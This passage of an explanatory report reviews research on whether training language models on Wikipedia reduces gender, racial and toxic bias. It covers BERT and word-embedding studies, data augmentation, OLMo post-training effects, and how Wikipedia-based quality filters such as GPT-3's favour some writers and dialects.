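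Wikipedia and Grokipedia also differ in how readers can check them. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) criticizes Grokipedia for blurring established knowledge into a single opaque voice. On Wikipedia, a reader who suspects that an article is biased can open its history, see who added a sentence and when, and read the argument about it. Wales's objection to the Gaza article and the replies to it are still in the archive of the article's discussion page.

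## Whether models trained on reference works are less biased

Wikipedia covers far more men than women, but a model trained on it isn't necessarily more biased than one trained on other text. To compare them, researchers have to train similar models on Wikipedia and on other text, then give both the same tests. The few who have done so found that the models trained on Wikipedia showed less hostility toward groups of people, but not clearly less stereotyping about men's and women's work.

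### The same model on Wikipedia and on web text

*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers trained Google's masked-word model BERT on English Wikipedia, on CC-100 (English pages from the web archive Common Crawl) and on both together. They trained four sizes of BERT on each, from 11 to 110 million parameters, for a total of twelve models. Each model trained for 8,000 steps, and every size received the text in the same order.

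To test for gender stereotypes, they gave the models sentences about 28 occupations, such as "___ is a nurse", and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he":

score = ln(p_she / π_she) − ln(p_he / π_he)

Here p is a pronoun's probability when the sentence names the occupation, and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. If a model gives "she" 0.60 and "he" 0.30 in the sentence about the nurse, but 0.20 and 0.60 when the occupation is hidden, the score is ln 3 − ln 0.5 = ln 6, or about 1.79. Naming the occupation has raised the odds of "she" against "he" sixfold, from 1:3 to 2:1. A score of zero means that naming the occupation doesn't change the odds.

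As the models got larger, the scores of those trained on Wikipedia moved slightly further from zero. The scores of those trained on web text seemed to move closer to zero, and the models trained on both had no consistent trend. The scores for nurses, yoga teachers and software engineers were unusually large across the models.

This is weak evidence that training on Wikipedia gives models stronger stereotypes. Ali and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and corpus, and 8,000 steps is a short training run, so a slight trend might not replicate.

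The formula also leaves out the best-known skew in Wikipedia, a general shortage of women in the text, because only differences between jobs can raise the scores. If a model gave "he" four times the probability of "she" in every sentence, whatever the job and even with the job hidden, all its scores would be zero.

The researchers looked for such differences by counting how often pronouns appear with each occupation in the two corpora. In the table, a positive figure means the pairing is relatively more common in the web text, and a negative figure means it is relatively more common in Wikipedia. Figures of about 1.64 or more in either direction are statistically significant.

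| Occupation | With "he", "him", "his" | With "she", "her", "hers" |
|---|---|---|
| professor | −4.14 | +1.33 |
| teacher | −3.37 | +2.47 |
| nurse | −0.25 | +2.87 |
| model | −1.00 | −1.64 |
| attorney | −0.56 | +0.65 |

Wikipedia and the web text are each more stereotyped than the other for some jobs. Wikipedia has more male professors and female models, while the web text has more female nurses. Male pronouns were relatively more common in Wikipedia for all ten occupations that Ali and colleagues listed, but the difference was significant only for professors and teachers.

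Their test for hostility gave a clearer result. They asked each model to complete sentences about some 50 groups, such as Muslim, elderly and gay people, and used an automatic classifier to score how negative the 20 most probable words were. The models trained on web text gave the most negative completions, those trained on Wikipedia gave the least negative, and those trained on both were in between. Larger models were generally more negative. Sentences that mention these groups are also almost always more negative in the web text itself than in Wikipedia.

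Negative wording is only a rough measure of toxicity. The models trained on web text often chose "stupid", "sick" or "insane", while those trained on Wikipedia chose words like "wrong", "injured" and "wounded". Calling people wounded counts as negative but doesn't insult them, so the scores probably understate how much less abusive the Wikipedia models were.

### Bias in a later task

Developers seldom use BERT just to fill in blanks. They usually train it further for a particular job, and bias from the first stage matters to users only if it affects how well that job is done. Ali and colleagues therefore trained all twelve models to recognise toxic sentences, then calculated a false positive rate for each group:

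false positive rate = harmless sentences wrongly flagged / all harmless sentences

They calculated this rate separately for the sentences that mention each group. If a forum used such a classifier to delete comments, a high rate for sentences about Muslims would mean that the forum often deleted harmless comments about them.

Negative associations grew with model size in the first test, but in the later task the typical false positive rate fell as models got larger, whichever corpus they were trained on, and the groups' rates became more alike. Ali and colleagues suggest that small models rely on crude shortcuts, such as treating any mention of certain groups as a sign of abuse, and that larger models learn better rules.

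Models of every size made unusually many errors on sentences containing "gay", "queer" or "homosexual", whichever corpus they were first trained on, including Wikipedia. Ali and colleagues think that these words appear too often in the toxic examples used for the later training. They cite Steed and colleagues, who found that differences between groups in a later task come mostly from that task's own data. Ali and colleagues tested only one task, using sentences built from templates, so bias in other uses of the same models might depend more on the original corpus.

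### Word embeddings from three corpora

In 2019, Lauscher and Glavaš compared embeddings built from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and a collection of tweets, all using the same method, GloVe. They scored the embeddings with WEAT, the word-association test in which zero means no difference.

| WEAT word sets | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| male/female names, career/family | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
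| maths/arts, male/female words | 1.2 | 1.1 | not significant |
| science/arts, male/female words | 1.3 | 1.3 | not significant |
| European/African American names, pleasantness (mean of three tests) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| flowers/insects, pleasantness | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| instruments/weapons, pleasantness | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Common Crawl scored higher than Wikipedia on seven of the ten WEAT tests, lower on one, and the same on two. The differences were mostly about 0.1, and the two corpora were nearly identical on gender. The largest differences were on tests of whether European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words, which agrees with Ali and colleagues' finding that web text is more hostile.

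Embeddings trained on tweets had the lowest score on every test, which surprised Lauscher and Glavaš. This included the tests of harmless associations with flowers and musical instruments, and there is no reason to think that Twitter users like flowers less than Wikipedia editors do. The tweet embeddings may have captured all associations more weakly. Tweets are short, and words like "algebra" and "symphony" are probably rare in them. A low WEAT score can mean that the text is fair or that the embeddings are poor, so the comparison doesn't establish that tweets are less prejudiced than Wikipedia.

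The method used to build the embeddings can matter more than the corpus. When Lauscher and Glavaš trained GloVe on Wikipedia, the three tests with African American names showed strong racial bias, with scores from 1.16 to 1.40. Two other methods, CBOW and fastText, showed no significant bias on the same tests, with scores slightly below zero.

Results also differed between language editions. With fastText, the score for associating mathematics with men was 1.47 on the Spanish Wikipedia, 1.30 on the English one and a non-significant 0.46 on the German one. On the Turkish Wikipedia it was −0.88, so mathematics was closer to the female words. Lauscher and Glavaš tested seven editions, of which the Turkish and Croatian are the smallest, and suggest that smaller corpora contain fewer biased statements. The German edition is the second largest but also had low scores, so size can't be the whole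 explanation.

### Adding dictionary definitions

Lauscher and Glavaš also tested Dict2Vec, which learns from dictionary definitions as well as Wikipedia. If dictionaries were neutral, its bias scores should be lower than those of methods that learn from Wikipedia alone.

| WEAT word sets | CBOW | GloVe | fastText | Dict2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maths/arts, male/female words | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
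| instruments/weapons, pleasantness | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.66 |
| flowers/insects, pleasantness | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| physical/mental conditions, duration | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.69 |

Dict2Vec scored highest on the test with mathematics and the arts and on the test with instruments and weapons. On the other tests, another method scored as high or higher. Dict2Vec could not be tested with African American names or with male and female first names because its vocabulary lacks most of the names.

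These results don't show that dictionaries are more biased than encyclopedias. Dict2Vec learned most of its associations from Wikipedia and used the dictionaries only to decide which words to place closer together. Lauscher and Glavaš believe this spreads existing biases between related words. For example, if training on Wikipedia has placed "algebra" close to male words, and the definitions link "algebra" to "equation", "equation" may move closer to male words too, even if no definition mentions men.

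Linking related words can also raise a WEAT score by shrinking its denominator, the spread of the individual words' association scores. Suppose two mathematical words have association scores of 0.3 and 0.1, and two artistic words have −0.1 and −0.3. The averages differ by 0.4, the spread is about 0.22, and the WEAT score is 1.79. If the definitions pull each pair together, the scores become 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The averages don't change, so mathematics as a whole is no closer to men than before, but the spread falls to 0.20 and the WEAT score rises to 2.

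A fairer test would train one method on Wikipedia with and without the dictionary. An and colleagues did roughly this by switching parts of DD-GloVe on and off. They found that pulling words towards their definitions barely changed the bias score for careers and families, so definitions alone probably don't add or remove much gender bias in an embedding.

### How few documents a score can depend on

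A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two corpora means little if a handful of articles could produce it. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out how much each document in a corpus contributes to a WEAT score. They define a document's contribution as the score for the whole corpus minus the score without that document:

contribution of document = B(whole corpus) − B(corpus without document)

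Training a new embedding with each document left out in turn would take far too long, so Brunet and colleagues estimated each document's contribution. GloVe starts from a table that counts how often words appear near each other, and this table is the sum of smaller tables, one for each document. The researchers subtracted one document's counts and calculated approximately how the vectors of the test words would move. To check the estimates, they removed sets of documents and trained new embeddings. The estimated and actual changes agreed very closely.

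The researchers applied this method to a version of the Simple English Wikipedia, which is written in basic English, with about 29,000 articles, and to 1.4 million New York Times articles. On the test that compares how close science and the arts are to male and female words, the Wikipedia embeddings scored 0.96 on average and the newspaper embeddings 1.14. The table shows how the score changed when the researchers removed the Wikipedia articles they expected to raise it most.

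| Articles removed | Share of all articles | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | −40% |
| 30 | 0.10% | −57% |
| 100 | 0.34% | −147% |
| 300 | 1.02% | −187% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means that the bias reversed and science became more closely associated with women than with men. Removing 0.07 percent of the New York Times articles was enough to reverse the bias.

Many of the influential newspaper articles had predictable subjects. Obituaries of male astronomers raised the score, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy lowered it. Astronomy came up so often partly because "astronomy" was the rarest of the eight science words in the test. Many other influential articles contained "hers", the rarest of the eight female words. An embedding places a rare word from few examples, so a few articles can move it a long way, and the WEAT score gives it as much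 weight as a common word.

Brunet and colleagues chose the ten articles for their effect on 32 test words, so deleting them would improve the score without doing much about the other words in the vocabulary. The 40 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the sexism in the Simple English Wikipedia those articles contain. Removing articles at random rarely changed a score significantly. WEAT scores are thus fairly stable under random removals but easy to manipulate, and two corpora could have different scores mainly because of how they use a few rare words.

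Even embeddings trained on identical text vary. When Brunet and colleagues retrained the embeddings with different random starting values, the science score had a standard deviation of 0.15 for the Simple English Wikipedia and 0.12 for the newspaper. Most of the differences that Lauscher and Glavaš found between Wikipedia and Common Crawl are no larger than these standard deviations.

The number of values in each embedding can also affect its bias score. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained embeddings with between 20 and 1,000 values per word on the same copy of English Wikipedia. With Word2Vec, the score for names and careers hardly changed, averaging 1.85 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The score for mathematics and the arts varied more, averaging 1.40 with a standard deviation of 0.49. The study found no general rule about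 whether embeddings with more values per word are more biased.

The small WEAT differences between Wikipedia and web text are too uncertain to rank the two by bias. The association between men and careers is a much more reliable finding. It was strong in both corpora and with every method that Lauscher and Glavaš tested on the names used to measure it, so training on Wikipedia doesn't remove it.

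### Changing what the corpus contains

Researchers can also look for the causes of bias by editing a corpus and training the same model again. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery did this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), using small models that resemble BERT. Training BERT once takes more than 500 hours of processor time on current hardware, while their models took about 30, so they could run several experiments.

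The models learned from the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child might hear and read. It includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and some Wikipedia text. Trhlik and colleagues compared it with a reconstruction of BERT's original corpus of Wikipedia and books.

| Content | Wikipedia and books | BabyLM corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Male terms (share of words) | 1.83% | 2.07% |
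| Female terms (share of words) | 1.30% | 1.03% |
| Male terms per female term | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Toxic sentences | 0.95% | 3.12% |
| Hateful sentences | 0.34% | 0.55% |

The corpus with more encyclopedic text was less toxic and less dominated by men. The difference in toxicity looks real, because the researchers read 200 of the flagged BabyLM sentences and most did contain slurs or very aggressive language. But the comparison doesn't isolate Wikipedia's effect, because the books may have supplied many of the female terms.

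To measure stereotypes, Trhlik and colleagues used two sets of test sentences in which a model can prefer a stereotype or its opposite. A score of 50 means that it prefers each equally often. They also tested grammar and general knowledge. Models that did better on those tests usually had stronger stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLM models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. A corpus that seems to produce a less biased model may therefore just produce a less capable one, so any comparison of corpora should report both stereotype and ability scores.

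Their first experiment used counterfactual data augmentation, which added gender-swapped copies of sentences and made the corpus 59 percent larger. Bias normally rises during training, but the added sentences largely prevented this. The model learned some grammar more slowly at first but had nearly caught up by the end.

Most of the reduction in bias came from balancing the genders rather than from repeating text. When Trhlik and colleagues instead added the same number of unchanged copies of random sentences, bias fell only a little. They also repeated the augmentation with four random starting values and got similar results each time.

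Next they deleted every toxic or hateful sentence, which reduced the stereotype scores considerably and made the model slightly worse at language. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt its language ability equally but did not reduce bias as much. When they instead had a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences contained the larger model's own biases.

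This shows that abusive text can contribute to stereotypes, even though toxicity and stereotyping are different problems. But replacing web text with an encyclopedia won't necessarily reduce stereotypes, because it also changes which people and jobs the text is about, whereas deleting toxic sentences leaves most of a corpus unchanged. Ali and colleagues' Wikipedia models were less hostile but did not become less stereotyped with size.

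In a third experiment, a program rewrote sentences by changing references to gender and race at random. This reduced bias more than adding swapped copies did, and slightly improved the model's language. Developers can therefore change how a corpus represents people instead of choosing a different corpus. They would still have to choose a standard for that representation, and both swapping methods aim to represent groups equally.

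### Tracing bias in larger models

Ali and colleagues suggest that mixing Wikipedia into a larger corpus might reduce bias. In their mixed models, half of the training steps used Wikipedia. Reference works make up a far smaller share of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, so even if the effect is real, it might be too small to notice in those models.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender stereotypes from the training corpus Dolma into the language model OLMo 7B. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents from the corpus and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had three versions of OLMo write more than three million short texts about the same jobs.

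The next table gives the distance from an even split between men and women, where 0 is an even split and 0.5 means everyone is the same sex. The base model was only pretrained. The second version was also trained on example answers, and the third on both example answers and pairs of better and worse answers.

| Occupations | Dolma | Base model | After example answers | After answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
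| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Management | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average of all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model had the same kind of skew as its corpus, but stronger. Part of the increase may come from how Thaler and colleagues counted. In the corpus they counted individual words, but in the models' output they counted whole texts and discarded any that mentioned both sexes.

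Later training made women more common in most jobs. This brought managers and programmers closer to an even split but moved cleaners and healthcare assistants further from it. Dolma and the final model were both 0.25 away from an even split on average, but Dolma had too few women by that standard and the final model mostly had too many. Jobs that people associate with men still had relatively few women. Later training changed the overall number of women more than the differences between jobs.

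Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found something similar in the more recent OLMo 3. They asked four versions of the model to write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's sex. Compared with the base model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on pairs of answers, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the base model made half of the people women, the final version would make about 76 percent of them women.

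The models represented a larger share of workers as women than in American workforce statistics, except in the most male-dominated jobs. The differences between stereotypically male and female jobs remained.

The example answers don't explain the increase. They contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, and they paired most of the 15 occupations mainly with men. So one can't predict a chatbot's output just by counting pronouns in its training text, although this works fairly well for a base model.

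A model can write about many women and still vary their lives less than men's. Gadhia and colleagues also found that when the prompt stated the person's sex, later training made the stories about men considerably more varied. Stories about women gained less variety than that after the first stage of later training, and did not become significantly more varied after the other two.

Some biases from pretraining are hard to change. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) examines a harmless kind of bias, a model's tendency to keep giving the same answer when many would do. For example, one version of OLMo 3 chose the monarch every time it was asked for a random popular butterfly. The researchers tested 4,442 such questions and put each one into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

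Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if it usually persists when the situation changes and shallow if it doesn't. The pretrained model had a deep preference on 9.8 percent of the questions, and the fully trained one on 12.6 percent. Shallow preferences rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. So most deep preferences probably came from pretraining, while later training added many shallow ones. When they trained a model to give more varied answers, deep preferences fell by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. If social stereotypes behave like preferences for butterflies, which nobody has established, those from pretraining will also be harder to remove.

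Stereotypes are still common in current models. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that a quarter of the harmful associations found in tests of 23 models from ten providers appeared in at least half of the models. Twelve models, for instance, linked Jewish people with jobs in finance. The paper suggests that shared pretraining data and similar post-training methods are the likely causes. Both are plausible, but agreement between models can't show which is responsible.

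The same difficulty affects research on political views. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues classified samples from the training data of three model families. Every dataset had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with 1.7 to 2.6 times as many in the pretraining data and 6.3 times as many in OLMo 3's example answers. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in the data (0.88 on average).

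Ceron and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the data caused the models' views. The four pretraining datasets also correlated with each other at 0.96, so a model's views would match almost any of them, including ones it wasn't trained on. Researchers therefore can't trace the views to a particular source, such as Wikipedia, by correlation alone.

The direct test would be to train a current model with and without Wikipedia and compare the two versions' stereotypes. None of these researchers did that. The closest evidence is Longpre and colleagues' finding that books and web pages contributed most to a smaller model's toxic output. For large models, then, there is some evidence that reference works are less toxic than other sources, but little evidence about whether they reduce stereotypes.

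### Whether models work equally well for all users

Most of these tests measure what a model writes about people, not how well it understands different people who write to it. Even Ali and colleagues' false positive rates are for sentences that mention a group, not sentences written by its members. A classifier could classify comments about Black Americans fairly and still misclassify comments in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak.

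Reference works are unlikely to correct the shortage of African American Language in training data, because their writers use standard English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 mostly English pretraining corpora and found that African American Language was underrepresented in all of them relative to the American population. In one corpus it made up 0.007 percent of the documents. In C4, a widely used collection of web pages, more than a quarter of the texts in African American Language may be inappropriate for a model to imitate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes.

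Replacing part of such a corpus with encyclopedia articles would remove some of those texts, along with other abuse from the web. But the model would also be trained on even less text that shows how speakers of African American Language actually write.

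## What happens when Wikipedia is used to select other text

A quality filter is a program that decides which web pages enter a training corpus. Many developers have treated Wikipedia, usually together with books and news, as a model of good writing, and used filters to keep pages that resemble it. Wikipedia can then influence most of a corpus, even if its own articles supply only a tenth of a percent of the words.

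### How the GPT-3 filter worked

OpenAI built an influential early filter of this kind for GPT-3. In an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues explain how it worked:

1. They gathered positive examples from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.
2. For negative examples, they took unfiltered pages from Common Crawl.
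3. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more typical of the reference text. It adds up the weights of a page's words to get a total z, and turns this into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z).
4. They scored the pages in Common Crawl, drew a random number for each, and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 − score.

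Nobody judged the quality of individual pages, so a well-written page could serve as a negative example because it came from the general crawl.

The random numbers follow a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare. A setting called α controls how rare the large ones are, and Brown and colleagues set it to 9. In the version their code uses, the chance that a number exceeds x is (1 + x)^−9, so

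chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

For example, a reconstruction of the filter gave very different scores to two articles from American high school newspapers. An interview in which a graduating student remembers a silly English class and recommends lots of coffee scored 0.001, while a report that Nike had chosen the football player Colin Kaepernick for an advertising campaign scored 0.99. The table adds two scores in between.

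| Page | Score | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation interview | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Invented page | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Invented page | 0.9 | 42% |
| Nike report | 0.99 | 91% |

The filter would keep about 2 out of every 1,000 pages like the interview and 914 out of every 1,000 like the news report. Brown and colleagues used random numbers instead of a fixed cutoff so that a few pages unlike the reference text would get through.

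For the Pile, Gao and colleagues used the same rule with α set to 3, and their only positive examples were pages linked from Reddit. This kept 24 percent of the pages, whereas an α of 9 would have kept 6 percent. They chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed, so whether a page counted as good enough depended partly on that amount.

### Which school newspapers score well

OpenAI did not release the filter, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. Their positive examples came in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and a public imitation of WebText, which is mostly mainstream news and popular blogs. Any preference in the rebuilt filter therefore comes from this mixture, of which Wikipedia is a third. The rebuilt filter correctly sorted 91.7 percent of a fresh set of texts.

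To see whose writing it favoured, the researchers collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers have similar purposes everywhere, and researchers can use a school's address to look up what kind of area it serves.

An article's subject had a large effect on its score. Among 10,000 opinion articles scored out of 100, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Longer articles also scored higher, by 9 points for each doubling in length, while articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

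Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and ran a regression, which estimates how the score changes with one feature when the others stay the same. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 0.01 means a change of one point out of 100.

| Feature | Coefficient | Change that goes with one extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069 | 14 percentage points less rural |
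| Share of local adults with a degree | +0.059 | 17 percentage points more |
| Local home values, per doubling | +0.010 | one doubling |
| Number of students, per doubling | +0.006 | about two doublings |
| Public rather than private school | +0.015 | – |

Each effect is modest, as the researchers acknowledge, but the effects add up. Suppose one school has 250 students, in a county that is 80 percent rural, where 15 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another has 1,000 students, in an entirely urban county, where 60 percent have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. Their predicted scores differ by about 11 points. An increase of that size, from 0.20 to 0.31, would nearly double a page's chance of getting into GPT-3's corpus, from 0.5 to 0.9 percent.

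Together, the features in the regression account for 14 percent of the variation between schools (an R-squared of 0.14). They also overlap too much to tell which matters most. When Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, which had a strong negative effect, the rural share and home values were no longer significant. When they added the students' race instead, the rural share stayed significant, and the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect.

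The school regression also doesn't control for the articles' topics. If students in cities write more often about national politics, that could explain part of their advantage. The sample covers only schools that used one website template, which probably excludes the poorest and the richest schools. The study gives good evidence that the filter favoured writing from better-off, urban places, but it doesn't show that the filter penalised the way rural students write.

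### Accuracy, grades and prizes

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other standards of good writing. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores (p = 0.085). With so many articles, a difference large enough to matter would probably have been significant. An article alleging that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

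They then scored 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students. The scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the examiners' grades, so the grades account for between 1 and 2 percent of the variation in scores. The essay question had a much larger effect. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, and essays about whether to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05, perhaps because travel led people to write about themselves. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and also lower than self-published fan fiction.

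The news result is a more serious criticism of the filter than its inability to grade essays, since Brown and colleagues designed it to clean up a web crawl. Wikipedia's editors reject many unreliable outlets, but a classifier that learns from the words in Wikipedia articles doesn't learn to check sources. It can recognise the style of an encyclopedia or newspaper, which anybody can imitate.

### Language ideology and the general-purpose corpus

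Sociolinguists use the term "language ideologies" for shared and often unspoken beliefs about language, such as the belief that the standard variety is clearer or more correct than the others. Gururangan and colleagues argue that the GPT-3 filter reinforces an ideology in which writing by wealthy, educated, urban people is more valuable. The term describes the filter's effect better than its makers' opinions, since a classifier has no beliefs and Brown and colleagues expressed none about rural students.

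According to Gururangan and colleagues, anyone who builds a corpus has to adopt some language ideology. The appropriate ideology depends on what the corpus is for, and different purposes can require conflicting ideologies. They conclude that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus".

No training corpus is general-purpose, if that means best for every purpose. A model trains on a limited number of words, so a developer who adds more graduation interviews has to leave out something else. The best mixture for answering exam questions will differ from the best one for helping teenagers write to their friends.

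Developers usually mean something weaker, a corpus that is good enough for many purposes, and models trained on one large mixture do handle a great variety of tasks. The school newspapers aren't evidence against this, because Gururangan and colleagues didn't train any language models on filtered text and so can't say whether the filter made any model work less well for rural students. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim, however. They ask developers to document how and why they select text, even if the reason is only that the text was available or improved test results.

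### Word lists and simple rules

Filters that don't use Wikipedia have similar problems. The makers of the web corpus C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "dirty" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages that discuss LGBTQ+ identities. A listed word may be an insult on one page, an ordinary expression on another and the subject of a health leaflet on a third.

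The list removed 8 percent of C4's pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21 percent of its text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion). The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Deas and colleagues counted the pages in both versions that a program identified as African American Language. The list cut the number from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37 percent, nearly five times the rate for all pages. The program makes many mistakes, and readers who speak African American Language often found none of its features in the pages the program picked out. The list also removed some pages that the makers of C4 wanted to remove. The readers judged the deleted texts inappropriate or stereotyped more often than the ones that stayed.

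In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose websites filters remove. They found 10.3 million sites with a page where the owners describe themselves, and extracted their interests, occupations and locations. They then took another page from each site and ran it through six quality filters and four programs that detect English.

One of the six is a set of rules from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. The rules remove pages that are too short or repetitive, contain too many symbols, or have too few common English words. The table shows the groups that lost the smallest and largest shares of their pages.

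| | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | law (19%) | women's fashion (47%) |
| Role | counsellor (16%) | jewellery designer (42%) |
| Region | Northern Europe (26%) | Eastern Asia (31%) |

When Lucy and colleagues read a sample from the heavily filtered subjects, they found that the pages with low scores for English mostly listed products and probably relied on pictures. A list of necklaces may teach a model little, so dropping it is reasonable, but the resulting corpus has much more text by counsellors than by jewellery designers.

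The filters that compare pages with reference text also partly selected pages by subject. One of them scores a page by how well a simple model trained on Wikipedia predicts its words. Its ranking of 50 subjects correlated at 0.86 with the ranking by a program that only estimates whether a page is in English. A low score from the Wikipedia filter may therefore mean only that a page has few ordinary English sentences. Language detectors also treat each page as being in one language, so they can discard English text from countries where people mix English with other languages.

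### Classifiers that score educational value

Many developers now select web pages by their educational value. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 according to written criteria. A much smaller model learns to imitate the ratings, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. The developer then keeps pages above a threshold, often 3. The best-known result is FineWeb-Edu, a selection from the web corpus FineWeb. The developers of Llama 3 and SmolLM3 have used similar classifiers.

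This procedure works without Wikipedia articles as positive examples, but Wikipedia's style still affects the scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but keep the information. They then scored both versions of each page with three classifiers.

| Classifier | Average rise in score | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
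|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

After rewriting, between 5 and 7 percent of the pages would pass the usual threshold of 3 although their originals had scored too low. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested with FineWeb-Edu. Part of the increase may be deserved, since a page without menus and slogans is easier to learn from. The rewriting model may also have altered some of the content.

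The large model's ratings seem to be part of the problem. Three students rated 100 of the pages by the same written criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But the researchers chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages.

These classifiers may also exclude more dialect than the older filters did. Deas and colleagues identified African American Language in about 0.03 percent of a sample of FineWeb and in 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth as much. The identification is unreliable, so the ratio is more informative than either figure. Few textbooks use African American Language, so selecting textbook-like pages would produce a gap even if dialect itself had no effect on the classifier's scores.

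In a more direct test, they gave 16 filters equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which is evidence against blaming Wikipedia in particular, but other filters with Wikipedia among their reference texts favoured mainstream English. The mainstream pages were also about 50% longer on average, and some filters give longer pages higher scores, so dialect may not explain the whole difference.

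Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics or tweets, but the web has few such transcripts.

### Whether filtering improves models

Defenders of quality filters can point out that much of the web is spam, menus, legal notices and computer code, and that models trained on filtered text do better. Brown and colleagues reported that their filter improved GPT-3's predictions on several kinds of text outside its training data. Soldaini and colleagues found that a 1.2-billion-parameter model did better throughout training when they filtered its web text.

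The evidence for the newer classifiers is similar. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) reports that selecting text by educational value worked significantly better than selecting it by rules in tests across 35 languages. Choosing more educational pages made training more efficient for the German model in *From Data to Device* (2026), and a version trained on rejected pages performed worst. These results give developers with limited budgets a good reason to filter.

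The benefit doesn't depend on resemblance to Wikipedia. Soldaini and colleagues filtered their web text using only simple rules, such as deleting lines without final punctuation. They also scored each page on how much it resembled Wikipedia, and about half of the text fell in the lowest group. To their surprise, the rules left that proportion unchanged, so the rules and the Wikipedia score must measure different things. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that a simple word-based classifier did best among several kinds of trained filter. The researchers also tested different reference texts, one of which was GPT-3's mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages.

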